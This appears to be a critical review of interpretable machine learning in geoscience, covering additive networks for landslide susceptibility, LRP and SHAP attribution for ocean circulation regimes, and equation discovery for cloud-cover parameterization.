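The contributions from aspect follow a single bell-shaped curve, 0.05 + 0.12 exp(−((aspect − 160)/60)²). In Dibang, the team counts a cell as landslide-prone if it scores above 0.767, so the network would flag the first cell but not the second, and aspect accounts for the whole difference. The model computes these contributions as part of the score, so finding them doesn't require a separate attribution method such as SHAP.

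Two things are harder to read. Slope appears in two of the products, so "how much is due to slope?" has no single answer in the table, although anyone can halve the slope and recompute both terms. The constants are also arbitrary: adding 0.1 to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every score the same. The team's own test shows this. They generated 1,000 examples from the formula

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − 2x₁x₂x₃x₄,

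where each x is 0 or 1, and the method picked out the right three products. The curve for x₁x₂ went from 0.1 to 1.1 and the curve for x₃x₄ from −0.25 to 0.75. Both rise by exactly 1, as they should, but their starting points mean nothing. Differences between two cells are therefore safer to interpret than the "absolute" contributions the team emphasises. The test was also an easy one in another respect, since the x's were random and independent of one another, and rainfall and distance to faults in the Himalaya are not.

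A product of two inputs also has to make physical sense before its curve can be interpreted. The team lists aspect times relief among the important terms in all three regions, but it is hard to see what physical quantity this product represents. An east-facing slope (90°) with 2,000 m of relief and a south-facing one (180°) with 1,000 m have the same product, so the term has to contribute the same amount for both. Because aspect runs from 0° to 360°, slopes at 1° and 359° lie at opposite ends of the scale even though they face almost the same way.

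### Accuracy in three regions

The AUC figures come from the supplement to the preprint version, *XAI Model for Accurate and Interpretable Landslide Susceptibility* (Youssef, Shao and colleagues, 2022).

| Model | Dibang | Range front | Lohit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| Additive network with products | 0.896 | 0.856 | 0.919 |
| Additive network, single inputs only | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.878 |
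| Logistic regression | 0.869 | 0.795 | 0.880 |
| Physical stability model | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.732 |
| Best single input | 0.756 (rainfall) | 0.696 (slope) | 0.760 (slope) |

By the team's own figures, the additive network keeps about 97, 94 and 99.7 per cent of the teacher's performance in the three regions, not over 98 per cent in all of them as the team writes. Even these percentages are generous, because they count the AUC of 0.5 that chance alone would give. Measured from 0.5, the additive network keeps 93, 86 and 99 per cent of the teacher's advantage. In the range front, the teacher misranks 8.8 per cent of pairs and the additive network 14.4 per cent. The more readable network therefore loses almost no accuracy in Lohit but quite a lot in the range front, where the team found that allowing products of three inputs improved performance by only about 1 per cent.

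The teacher and the additive network use the same selected inputs, so this is a clean comparison of a complex model with a simple one. Rudin's claim that simple and complex models should perform about equally on meaningful, structured data holds in one of the three regions. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using physical inputs, because the team did not train a susceptibility model on raw images or heights. It also doesn't show how much is lost through feature selection, because the team trained even the teacher only on the candidates that came through the tournament.

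The additive network's lead over logistic regression comes mostly from products of inputs, such as slope times rainfall. With single inputs only, the network is slightly behind logistic regression in Dibang and Lohit and ahead in the range front. Adding products raises its AUC by 0.03 to 0.04. The team did not give products to logistic regression, a much simpler model, so the table does not show how much it would also have improved.

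The preprint also includes a conventional deep network, trained with a standard optimiser, which scored 0.837, 0.762 and 0.835. The additive network beats it easily, but so does logistic regression in every region, so the deep network was probably badly trained. The teacher is a better comparison for the additive network.

The physical model is another weak opponent. It computes a failure index, the ratio of the forces pulling the soil downhill to those holding it in place:

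FI = (slope / threshold slope) × 1 / (1 − W ρ_w/ρ_s),

where W is the wetness of the soil from 0 (dry) to 1 (saturated) and ρ_w/ρ_s is the density of water relative to wet soil, about one half. Lacking field measurements, the team assumed the same soil properties everywhere and used average annual rainfall in place of storm rainfall. The result did no better than slope alone in the range front and worse in Lohit. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that calibration could improve it. As with the Coulomb criterion for aftershocks, beating an uncalibrated formula is weak evidence that a network has found new physics.

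Most warnings would be false, as with the aftershocks. At the threshold the team chose for Dibang, the additive network flags 85 per cent of landslide cells and 21 per cent of the others. Landslides cover about 0.5 per cent of the region, so only about 2 per cent of flagged cells contain one. The flags may be accurate enough for deciding where to send a survey team, but they are a poor basis for refusing a permit.

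### Test cells next to training cells

All the Himalayan AUC figures depend on how the researchers chose their test data. They laid a pattern of large and small squares over each region, trained on the large squares (70 per cent of the area) and tested on the small ones. Every small square has training squares on all four sides.

Similarities between neighbouring areas make such a test easier. The rainfall data have a resolution of about 5 square kilometres, so some 5,600 neighbouring cells share essentially one measurement. A large landslide can cross the edge of a square and appear in both the training and test sets. Most importantly, inputs such as elevation and distance to faults change smoothly across the map, so together they work somewhat like coordinates. If a band of weak rock that no input records causes a cluster of landslides at about 1,450 m elevation and 3.2 km from a fault,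 a flexible network can learn that combination. It will then correctly predict the landslides in the adjacent test square, but it will be wrong in another valley where the same combination occurs on strong rock.

This is spatial leakage, which can inflate all the scores and distort the comparison between models. The teacher can learn arbitrary combinations of inputs, while the additive network can use only single inputs and pairwise products. Some of the teacher's advantage in the range front may therefore come from recognising places, which would not help elsewhere. If so, using the readable network loses less accuracy than the gap in the table. The opposite is also possible, since the teacher may have learned real interactions that would carry over to other regions.

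The confidence intervals do not help with this. For Dibang, the team scored the trained additive network on ten random halves of the test cells and reported an interval of 0.898 to 0.902 for its AUC. All ten halves come from the same squares, and the network was not retrained between them. The 959 landslides in Dibang cover about 10,500 cells, or 11 each on average, so treating each cell as separate evidence greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

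The split does suit the team's stated purpose, which was to build a model that represents the whole of a mapped region equally well. Nearby test cells are realistic for filling gaps in an existing map, but testing on them does not measure how well the model would do in a region without a landslide map, where a planner would need it most. Measuring that would require training on Dibang and testing on Lohit, or at least holding out whole valleys. DeVries and colleagues did something similar when they split their data by earthquake. The team instead trained a separate network for each region, so how well a network would work in a different region is unknown.

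The choice of test data matters even more for newer models. Some landslide models from 2026 combine convolutional networks, which scan a map with small filters to pick up local detail, with transformers, which relate distant parts of a map to one another. This combination gives them more ways to recognise a place. Other recent work uses physics to improve the training data. Earlier models picked sites with no mapped landslide at random and labelled them as stable, though some of those sites may have been about to slide. The newer work uses a slope-stability calculation to help choose these sites.

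### Whether rain on steep slopes is the cause

The most important term is slope times annual rainfall in Dibang, and slope times the number of extreme events in Lohit and the range front. In each case the curve rises steeply and then levels off. Aspect also matters, with the highest credit going to roughly south-facing slopes (about 145° to 180°). Youssef and colleagues conclude that the combination of steepness and rain controls landslides here, and that southern slopes slide more because moist air arrives from the Bay of Bengal. They rank the terms by how much the average credit differs between landslide cells and other cells. This difference measures correlation, although they call the results "causal rankings".

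The paper gives a physical reason to expect the curve to level off if rain caused the landslides. Rain soaks into the soil and raises the water pressure in its pores, which weakens the soil, but this effect stops growing once the soil is saturated. Saturation can at most double the failure index. Landslides caused by earthquakes, by contrast, increase ever faster with slope, and no earthquake above magnitude 5.0 struck the area in the 30 years before the images were taken.

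On its own, the product of slope and rainfall only roughly matches the failure index. The product is 1,400 both for a gentle slope of 0.2 with 7,000 mm of rain and for a steep slope of 1.0 with 1,400 mm. But with the team's threshold slope of 1, the gentle slope has a failure index of at most 0.4 even when saturated, far from failing, while the steep one reaches 1.0 when dry. Other terms in the network can compensate for this mismatch.

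The effect of rainfall is also hard to separate from that of geology. In Dibang, rainfall has a correlation of −0.83 with distance to the major faults, and that distance alone has an AUC of 0.744, almost the same as rainfall's 0.756. Rock type also changes between the front of the range and the interior, but it isn't among the inputs. In the range front, where rainfall no longer decreases with distance from the faults, rainfall alone has an AUC of 0.525, barely better than chance. In Lohit, the logistic regression gives both rainfall measures negative coefficients, as if more rain meant fewer landslides. Those signs are unreliable because the two measures have a correlation of 0.86, so the regression can shift weight between them. The additive network also has to divide the effect among these correlated inputs.

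The landslide map may also contribute to the finding. The team drew it with a convolutional network that took slope, annual rainfall and the failure index as inputs alongside the satellite images. If that network was more likely to label steep, wet ground as a landslide, the susceptibility model would learn the same bias from the map. The effect is probably small, because an expert corrected the map and it matched a manual one for over 90 per cent of landslides larger than four cells, but it would favour the conclusion the team reached.

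The team tested whether plant cover could instead explain the effect of aspect. If plant roots held the soil together, greener slopes should slide less, but satellite measurements show that south-facing slopes are greener, and they slide more. Lighting could also affect the result. The mapping satellite passes over in mid-morning, when the November sun is in the south-south-east, so slopes facing that way are the best lit and scars on shaded north-facing slopes are easier to miss. The team checked its map against sharper images, which should reduce this bias, but the aspect curve doesn't show by how much.

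The claim that climate matters more than slope is even less certain. In the 2022 version, which uses only single inputs, climate outweighs slope in 38 per cent of localities in Lohit. In the 2023 version, which also includes products of inputs and adds up the credits differently, the figure is 54 per cent. Both versions count aspect as a climate input, although the team calculates it from the shape of the ground. Classing it as terrain could change the result, even with the same network.

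Landslides with known dates would be much better evidence. The rainfall figures are averages for 1998 to 2009 and the landslides come from images taken in 2017, so no landslide can be linked to a particular storm. The team suggests mapping landslides over several years and matching them to the events that triggered them.

### Named quantities inside the network

Another way to tie a network to causes is to feed its output into a physical model. ScIReN, a 2025 model of carbon in soil, uses a transparent network to predict the named parameters of a soil-carbon model, such as decay rates, from environmental inputs. The soil-carbon model then calculates how much carbon the ground holds. A landslide version might predict soil wetness from rainfall and terrain, then use the failure index to calculate stability. Scientists could check the predicted wetness against field measurements, which is impossible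 with a credit of 0.38 for slope times rainfall.

The parameters still need that check, because a network can produce the correct final answer with the wrong parameters. In the simplest soil model, the carbon stock settles at the yearly input divided by the decay rate. An input of 2 kg per square metre with 10 per cent decaying each year gives a stock of 20 kg, and so does an input of 1 kg with 5 per cent decaying. A network trained only on carbon stocks could learn either pair. If the plants stopped growing, the first soil would lose 2 kg in the first year and the second only 1 kg.

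## Ocean circulation regimes in the North Atlantic and Southern Ocean

Unlike the additive landslide network, an ordinary network needs a separate attribution method to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Oceanographers have applied two such methods, LRP and SHAP, to networks that divide the ocean into regions with similar physics. Theory predicts which inputs should matter in a given current, so they could check the attributions against it rather than rely on intuition.

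In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the field with a deliberately easy test. They trained a small network to distinguish El Niño, when the eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm, from La Niña, when it is unusually cold. The input was a global map of one month's sea-surface temperature anomalies, which is closer to a raw input than to a physical one. The network classified all 168 test months correctly. LRP assigned most of the relevance to the tropical Pacific, and the relevance shifted east or west depending on where each El Niño was centred.

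So LRP can find a signal when researchers already know where it is. Toms and colleagues labelled each month using the average temperature anomaly in one box of the Pacific, so a linear rule that averaged the same box would classify the months almost perfectly. They report that linear regression classified only 81.5 per cent of months correctly, and they suggest that the network's nonlinearity matters. That doesn't follow, because their regression weighted every part of the globe by how closely its temperature tracks the average in the box.

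### Two ways to divide up a score

LRP starts with the network's output score and divides it among the neurons that produced it. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and continues down to the inputs. Under the ε rule, which the ocean studies use, neuron i receives the credit

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the credit of neuron j in the layer above, zᵢⱼ is the output of neuron i times the weight connecting it to j, and zⱼ is the sum of zᵢⱼ over all i. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

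SHAP needs only the network's outputs. It compares the score with and without input i, for every subset S of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)].

Here F is the full set of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when the inputs are added one at a time in random order.

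Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer. Wind stress curl is x₁ = 2 and sea level is x₂ = 1, on scales where 0 is average. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3,

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1,

score = 2h₁ + 3h₂ = 9.

Of the score of 9, h₁ contributed 6 and h₂ contributed 3, so LRP assigns them those credits. Two thirds of h₁ came from wind and one third from sea level, so wind gets 4 of its credit and sea level gets 2. In h₂, wind contributed 2 and sea level −1 to a total of 1, so wind gets 2/1 × 3 = 6 and sea level gets −1/1 × 3 = −3. In total, wind gets a credit of 10 and sea level gets −1.

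Suppose SHAP removes an input by setting it to 0. The score is 0 with neither input, 10 with wind alone, 2 with sea level alone and 9 with both. Adding sea level raises the score by 2 if wind is absent and lowers it by 1 if wind is present. SHAP averages these changes, which gives sea level a value of 0.5.

| Method | Credit to wind | Credit to sea level |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule | 10 | −1 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 7 | 2 |
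| LRP as Toms and colleagues apply it | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| SHAP | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 9, yet sea level counts against the prediction in one row and for it in the others. The arithmetic is correct in each row, but the methods assign credit differently. In this network, the ε rule reflects the effect of a small change in sea level at this point, while SHAP also includes the effect sea level would have if wind were average. The third row comes from a rule that ignores negative weights and then, in the last step, divides credit in proportion to the squares of the weights, without using the input values.

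### Regimes from the vorticity balance

The Atlantic's overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Climate models suggest that it will weaken as the planet warms, but a single figure for its strength does not show which processes are changing. *Revealing the Impact of Global Heating on North Atlantic Circulation* (Sonnewald and Lguensat, 2021) sets out to map those processes with a method called THOR.

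It rests on the balance of vorticity, the spin of the water. Added up from surface to seabed and averaged over many years, the terms for each column of water satisfy

βV = (1/ρ₀) ∇×(p_b∇H) + (1/ρ₀) ∇×τ + ∇×A + ∇×B.

On the left, V is the column's total northward flow. The Coriolis parameter f, which is proportional to the sine of latitude, sets how strongly the Earth's rotation deflects a current, and β is the rate at which f increases northwards. The first term on the right is the twist from pressure p_b acting on a seabed of varying depth H. The second is the curl, or twisting effect, of the stress τ from wind and bottom drag. A accounts for the momentum that the currents carry, B accounts for sideways friction, and ρ₀ is the density of seawater.

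Over much of the open ocean, the wind term nearly balances the northward flow term. With a wind stress curl of −10⁻⁷ newtons per cubic metre, β of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per metre per second and a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre, the northward flow per metre of width, V, is −5 square metres per second. Across 5,000 km of ocean, 25 million cubic metres of water flow south every second.

The regimes come from an earlier paper by Sonnewald and others, who calculated all five terms at each point of a global ocean model fitted to observations from 1992 to 2013. They grouped the points with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats. This gave six regimes. Two have the balance between wind and northward flow, with opposite signs. The "transitional" regime covers areas where dense water forms and sinks. The "momentum-driven"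 regime, in which all the terms are small, includes the North Atlantic Current, which continues the Gulf Stream towards Europe. The other two are a Southern Ocean regime and a "nonlinear" one that combines several small groups in which the A term is large.

Most climate models do not save the data needed to calculate the five terms. Sonnewald and Lguensat therefore trained a network to predict the regime from eight inputs that are easier to get: wind stress curl, sea level, seabed depth, f, and the north–south and east–west gradients of sea level and depth. They chose each input for its connection to the balance. Sea level, for example, stands in for pressure at the seabed. The network has four hidden layers and about 1,600 parameters, and the final prediction is the average of the outputs from 50 separately trained copies.

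### What the eight inputs can recover

The averaged network classified about 84 per cent of the validation points correctly. Always choosing the most common regime would have been correct for 25 per cent. The network correctly identified at least 85 per cent of the points in each of five regimes, but only 60 per cent of those in the nonlinear regime.

Because the regimes were made by clustering the five terms, anyone with all five can find the nearest cluster centre and identify the regime with 100 per cent accuracy, without a network. Using the eight substitutes instead therefore lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points. About 60 per cent of the errors occur in the nonlinear regime, which makes sense because none of the inputs measures the momentum that currents carry.

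To test the network under different conditions, Sonnewald and Lguensat ran it on a second ocean model, CESM1, for which they could calculate the five terms. The regions the network assigned to each regime had much the same average balances as before, apart from some difference in the nonlinear regime. They give no accuracy figure for this test.

They then applied the network to a climate model, ESM4.1, under rising carbon dioxide. After carbon dioxide was abruptly quadrupled, the regime associated with sinking water moved west of the undersea ridge that runs south-west from Iceland and spread in the Labrador Sea, where the water that sinks is lighter. The predicted regimes also put the Gulf Stream further north and the North Atlantic Current further east. All three changes are associated with weaker overturning, and overturning in the climate model did weaken. Nobody can check the predicted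 regimes directly, because the climate model's archive lacks the terms that define them. The network can also only assign points to the six present-day regimes, even if warming creates a new one, though the team left a point blank unless more than 75 per cent of the predictions for it agreed.

Another weakness is that the inputs give the network the exact latitude through the Coriolis parameter f, which depends on latitude alone, although Sonnewald and Lguensat point out that latitude and longitude are not themselves inputs. Winds vary with latitude in similar ways in the Pacific and the Atlantic, so a network could learn which regime is usual at 45° north in one ocean and predict the same regime at that latitude in the other. It would do well on an ocean it had never seen, but make errors in a warmer climate in which the regimes move north.

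Because the inputs are named, some causes of a regime change can also be ruled out without an attribution method. Latitude and the shape of the seabed are the same in the historical and future runs, so f, depth and the two depth gradients cannot change at any location. Any change in the predicted regime between the runs must come from the wind stress curl, the sea level or the gradients of sea level.

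### The first audit

Sonnewald and Lguensat used LRP to check that the network's skill did not come from chance correlations. Wind stress curl contributed most positively to the prediction of every regime except the nonlinear and momentum-driven ones. For one of the two wind-balanced regimes, depth counted in favour of the prediction over deep, flat seabed and against it over the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. They expected this because the seabed plays little part in that regime. They remark that wind alone might predict five of the six regimes well. Retraining with wind as the only input would test this much more directly than LRP can.

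They checked the LRP results with LIME, which changes the inputs slightly, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. LIME's maps looked similar to LRP's, but most of the negative credits faded or vanished. They preferred LRP, partly because its results were physically plausible. This is circular if those results then serve as evidence that the network has learned physics. They also ask whether such methods are meant to confirm existing beliefs or to provide new insight.

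Making the network traceable may also have reduced its accuracy somewhat. The seabed term in the vorticity balance depends on products of gradients, such as the east–west gradient of pressure times the north–south gradient of depth. A network with a built-in multiplication step might have learned this term more easily. Sonnewald and Lguensat left out this step because LRP was not designed for networks that multiply two paths together.

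### LRP and SHAP on the same network

Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced each weight in the network with a probability distribution. Drawing weights from these distributions gives many slightly different networks, and the spread of their predictions measures the model's uncertainty. On the Atlantic, which was not in the training data, the new network's accuracy was 80 per cent, about the same as the original network's.

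Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures the uncertainty of a prediction, where p is the probability of each regime. It is 0 if one regime has all the probability and 0.69 if two have half each. Entropy tended to be higher where the prediction was wrong, so it gives users some warning of errors, but not always. Off the north coast of South America, for example, the network was almost certain and wrong. Nearly all such errors lay along the borders of the nonlinear regime.

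Clare and colleagues then applied both LRP and SHAP to the sampled networks. Eight inputs have only 256 subsets, so they could calculate SHAP exactly instead of using the usual approximations, which would have wrongly assumed that the inputs were independent. They used each method to assess whether an input helped or hindered the prediction, and looked closely at a few places where the theory is well established.

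According to both methods, wind stress curl was strongly helpful in the wind gyre (the large circular current that the wind drives) and where the Gulf Stream leaves the American coast. The results for the Coriolis parameter were much less consistent.

| Place | Theory | LRP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Stream leaving the coast | important | strongly helpful | helpful |
| North Atlantic Drift | important | strongly unhelpful | helpful |
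| Wind gyre | somewhat important | strongly unhelpful | irrelevant |

The North Atlantic Drift is a geostrophic current, meaning that the Coriolis force balances the pressure pushing water from high sea level towards low. Its eastward speed is −(g/f) ∂η/∂y, where g is gravity, f is the Coriolis parameter, η is sea level and y points north. Because the Drift flows largely eastwards, the north–south gradient of sea level should matter most, but SHAP gave it almost no credit and LRP rated it strongly unhelpful. Clare and colleagues therefore seem generous in concluding that SHAP agrees strongly with theory there because it gives credit to f, sea level and the east–west gradient of sea level.

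In the gyre, neither attribution method's results match the theory for f. The team suggests that the network handles low values of f, near the equator, badly. The methods could then be correctly showing a flaw in the network, but they give different results for how the network uses f, so they can't confirm this.

Clare and colleagues compare LRP and SHAP ratings for seven inputs or pairs of inputs in each of six regimes. The methods differ in 17 of the 42 ratings, and in six of those they give opposite signs. The team still says that the methods generally agree and that the study has no "disagreement problem". It attributes the differences to the way each method works or to places where the network is uncertain. But in the Southern Ocean regime, where the predictions are mostly confident and correct, depth is unhelpful according to LRP and helpful according to SHAP.

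In the momentum-driven regime, wind stress curl is unhelpful under LRP but strongly helpful under SHAP. This is one of the six reversals, and it may result from LRP's ε rule, which multiplies each input's value by a weight. An input that is exactly average is 0 after rescaling, so it receives no relevance. The regime's distinguishing feature is that everything is small, so a weak wind curl may be the best evidence for it, but LRP would assign that input almost no relevance.

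### Attribution as a guide in the Southern Ocean

*Southern Ocean Dynamics Under Climate Change* (Yik, Clare and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the Antarctic Circumpolar Current, which flows eastwards around Antarctica. The researchers used a climate model with a quarter-degree grid, fine enough to include some of the ocean's eddies. K-means did not work well on data this detailed, so they used a different clustering method, again with six regimes.

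Early versions of the network could not tell certain pairs of regimes apart, and attribution revealed spurious correlations between inputs and regimes, so the team added two inputs, the total east–west and north–south transport of water. The north–south transport is a large addition because, apart from a factor of density, it is the V in the vorticity balance. Since f determines latitude and therefore β, the network now receives one of the five defining terms almost directly.

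Even so, accuracy was only 65 to 70 per cent in the eastern Pacific, the validation region. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 80 per cent for the Atlantic, because the grid, the clustering and the test region all differ. As in the Bayesian study, the network's wrong predictions were on average less certain than its correct ones.

Yik and colleagues trained the network on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, then compared its predictions for 1992–2013 with those for 2080–2100 under high emissions. The predicted regime changed where the current crosses the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge, at about 60° south. The prediction was also highly uncertain there, so it was weak evidence on its own. LRP and SHAP results were generally consistent, with both showing wind stress curl, depth and sea level as relevant.

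The team used this as a hint about where to look in the simulated winds and currents. At 166° west, the core of the current moves north, away from the ridge, while the wind stress curl strengthens just north of the ridge. Away from the ridge, the seabed constrains the flow less, so the flow strengthens. This evidence comes from the climate model's own winds and currents, so it doesn't depend on whether the attributions were right.

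The attributions alone could not have supported that conclusion, because they show how much each input contributed to the regime predicted for 2080–2100, not to the change since 1992–2013. Depth can contribute strongly to the prediction in both periods. But because the depth at any point is the same in both, it can affect the change only by altering how the network responds to the wind, the sea level or the flow.

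### A benchmark with known answers

When an attribution disagrees with theory, the error can lie in the attribution method or in the network. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) made the comparison stricter by using synthetic data for which they knew the true contribution of each input. They generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells and realistic correlations between cells. The target was the sum of 458 piecewise-linear functions, one for each cell, so a cell's true contribution was the value of its function. They trained a network until it explained 99 per cent of the variance in the target, then compared each method's attributions with the true contributions.

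| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) | about 0 |
| Input value times gradient | about 0.8 |
| LRP, basic rule | about 0.8 |
| Setting one input at a time to zero | about 0.8 |

The basic rule is the ε rule with ε set to zero, so the result favours the version of LRP used in the ocean studies. The version that counts only positive contributions did worse. It gave every cell the same sign as the prediction and highlighted cells that lowered the output as well as those that raised it. Toms and colleagues used a rule of this kind for El Niño, so their maps may show which cells influenced the network's prediction without separating evidence for El Niño from evidence against it.

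A correlation of 0.8 is good, but many credits can still be wrong, even with a nearly perfect network and a million examples. Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear model, which explained 65 per cent of the variance. Input times gradient gives each input's exact contribution to a linear model's output, yet these credits had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the true contributions, a shortfall due entirely to the model. Credits that describe a model perfectly can therefore still be wrong about the climate, as with the correlated slope and relief in the erosion example.

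The ocean networks are also a harder case than the benchmark. The benchmark's artificial target has no interactions between inputs, whereas the vorticity balance contains products. The benchmark network uses neurons that output zero for negative values, like those in the worked example, while the ocean networks use tanh neurons. For networks of the first kind, the basic LRP rule gives the same credits as input times gradient, but Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the rule has failed with some other types of neuron, such as the sigmoid. Tanh, unlike the sigmoid, gives 0 for an input of 0, so the failure may not carry over. The benchmark does not test this, nor does it test SHAP.

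### Whether fewer inputs give better explanations

Correlated inputs may confuse attribution, so Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, tested whether removing some of them helps in weather forecasting models. Three logistic regressions predicted whether a storm would bring severe hail, severe wind or a tornado, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted whether a road surface would freeze.

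They first discarded groups of inputs that were strongly correlated with others, such as averages over a storm that largely repeated its peak values. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of redundant inputs to zero, and kept the inputs with nonzero coefficients. This reduced the storm models from 113 inputs to about 30 or fewer, with 13 for tornadoes, and the road model from 30 to 11, while performance stayed practically the same.

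Removing correlated inputs improved the explanations more than the forecasts. Different methods had ranked the same input very differently, and the spread between their rankings shrank by a factor of 2 to 10. Flora and colleagues also measured faithfulness, or how well an input's importance score matches its contribution to the model's performance. With all the inputs, SHAP, LIME and the regression coefficients were generally more faithful than permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values. After the correlated inputs were removed, the traditional form of permutation importance was the most faithful. The best method therefore depends on how correlated the inputs are, and may change after feature selection.

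These results concern how inputs rank across a whole model, not how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and none of the models was a neural network. Better agreement does not show that the remaining inputs are the true causes, because the penalty tends to keep only one of two nearly identical inputs.

A simple way to try the same idea on the ocean network would be to retrain it without the two depth gradients. LRP and SHAP both assigned these inputs little importance in all six regimes, although the seabed term in the vorticity balance contains the gradient of depth. Removing them would leave six inputs and cut the number of subsets for SHAP from 256 to 64. If accuracy held up, the gradients were dispensable, perhaps because the other inputs carry the same information. A drop in accuracy would mean that both methods had underestimated the gradients' importance, even though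 their results agreed.

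## Cloud cover in climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, typically 50 to 100 km wide. Many clouds are much smaller than that, so the model uses a parameterization to estimate their properties from the average conditions in each cell. One of these properties is cloud cover, the fraction of the cell that clouds occupy. As *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON* (2021) explains, the climate model ICON uses cloud cover directly to calculate radiation, cloud water and cloud ice, so an error in cloud cover shifts the model's energy balance.

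ICON's standard scheme, which Sundqvist and others published in 1989, relies almost entirely on relative humidity (RH). Below a threshold there is no cloud, and above it

cover = 1 − √((RH_sat − RH) / (RH_sat − RH₀)),

where RH₀ is the threshold and RH_sat the humidity at which the cell is fully cloudy. With a threshold of 70 per cent and full cover at 100 per cent, air at 85 per cent humidity has a cloud cover of 29 per cent.

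Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a more accurate cloud cover scheme that people could still read. They trained it on ICON simulations with a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to simulate storms explicitly. They counted a cell on this grid as cloudy if it held more than 1 mg of condensate (cloud water and ice) per kg of air, then averaged the results onto an 80 km grid. The target is therefore simulated rather than observed cloud cover, and the simulation still distorts shallow clouds. For validation they held out two blocks of about ten days each, which avoids most leakage.

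### Choosing inputs one at a time

The team started with 24 physical inputs. Seven describe the air in the cell: wind speed, temperature, pressure, specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per kg of air), relative humidity, cloud water and cloud ice. Another 14 are the first and second vertical derivatives of those seven. The last three are height, surface pressure and the fraction of the cell that is land.

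Sequential feature selection then works as follows.

1. Start with no inputs.
2. For each remaining candidate, train a model on the inputs chosen so far plus that candidate.
3. Keep the candidate whose model has the highest R², the share of variance explained.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough inputs.

Choosing three inputs this way takes 24 + 23 + 22 = 69 networks, whereas trying every set of three takes 2,024. The saving has a drawback, because the algorithm can miss two inputs that are useful only together. The team could afford to check only the first two choices against a full search, and they were the same. (For W boson jets, physicists have used a trained network to guide each choice.)

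For neural networks, the inputs selected were, in order, relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the vertical gradient of relative humidity. The first three held the same positions in all ten runs on different random samples. For linear models, the first inputs selected were relative humidity, temperature and the humidity gradient, because these models cannot express the strongly nonlinear effect of condensate.

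Relative humidity came first for every type of model, even though the team had defined cloudy cells by condensate alone. It is a function of pressure, temperature and specific humidity, which were all candidates, so its only advantage is that the model doesn't have to learn that function.

| Number of inputs | Inputs added | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water | 0.933 | about 116 |
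| 4 | temperature | 0.944 | about 97 |
| 5 | vertical gradient of relative humidity | 0.962 | about 66 |
| 10 | four more derivatives, surface pressure | about 0.98 | 34.6 |
| 24 | all the others | about 0.98 | 30.5 |

The errors are in squared percentage points of cloud cover, and the approximate values are conversions between R² and squared error. The last 14 inputs together reduce the error by 4, less than the fifth input does alone.

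### The Pareto front

A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is at least as good on both error and complexity and better on one of them. Grundner and colleagues measured complexity as the number of adjustable parameters. Four of their candidate equations have 9, 10, 11 and 11 parameters and squared errors of 160, 107, 104 and 137, respectively. The first three are on the front, since each extra parameter reduces the error. The fourth is not, because the third has the same number of parameters and a smaller error.

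The next table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points of cloud cover. The figure for the Sundqvist scheme comes from *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024). The approximate parameter counts are calculated from the published layer sizes and ratios.

| Model | Inputs | Parameters | Error | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundqvist scheme, refitted | humidity, pressure, land or sea | 8 | up to 25 | no |
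| Best linear model | 10 | about 12 | 15.8 | no |
| Best polynomial | 10 terms | about 12 | 13.8 | no |
| Shortest equation | 3 | 9 | 12.6 | yes |
| Second equation | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | yes |
| Chosen equation | 5 | 11 | 10.2 | yes |
| Small network | 4 | about 1,000 | 9.8 | yes |
| Small network | 5 | about 1,000 | 8.1 | yes |
| Network | 10 | about 9,000 | 5.9 | yes |
| Network | 24 | about 10,000 | 5.5 | yes |
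| Whole-column network | 163 | about 110,000 | 5.8 | no |

The simplest model on the front is a two-parameter version of the Xu-Randall scheme. After fitting, it sets cloud cover roughly equal to relative humidity wherever there is condensate.

These results separate two sources of error that many comparisons mix together. Cutting a network's inputs from 24 to five raises the squared error from 31 to about 66. Replacing the five-input network with the chosen equation, which uses the same inputs, raises it to 104. Roughly half of the extra error therefore comes from discarding inputs and half from the simpler form. Beucler and colleagues write that the equation "rivals deep learning models". That is generous, since its root-mean-square error is almost twice that of the best network, although it has only about a thousandth of the parameters.

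Using physical inputs in place of rawer ones doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here. The whole-column network takes in conditions at every level of the atmosphere but does slightly worse than the 24-input network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24-input network also gets wind speed and was trained on a sample with fewer clear cells.

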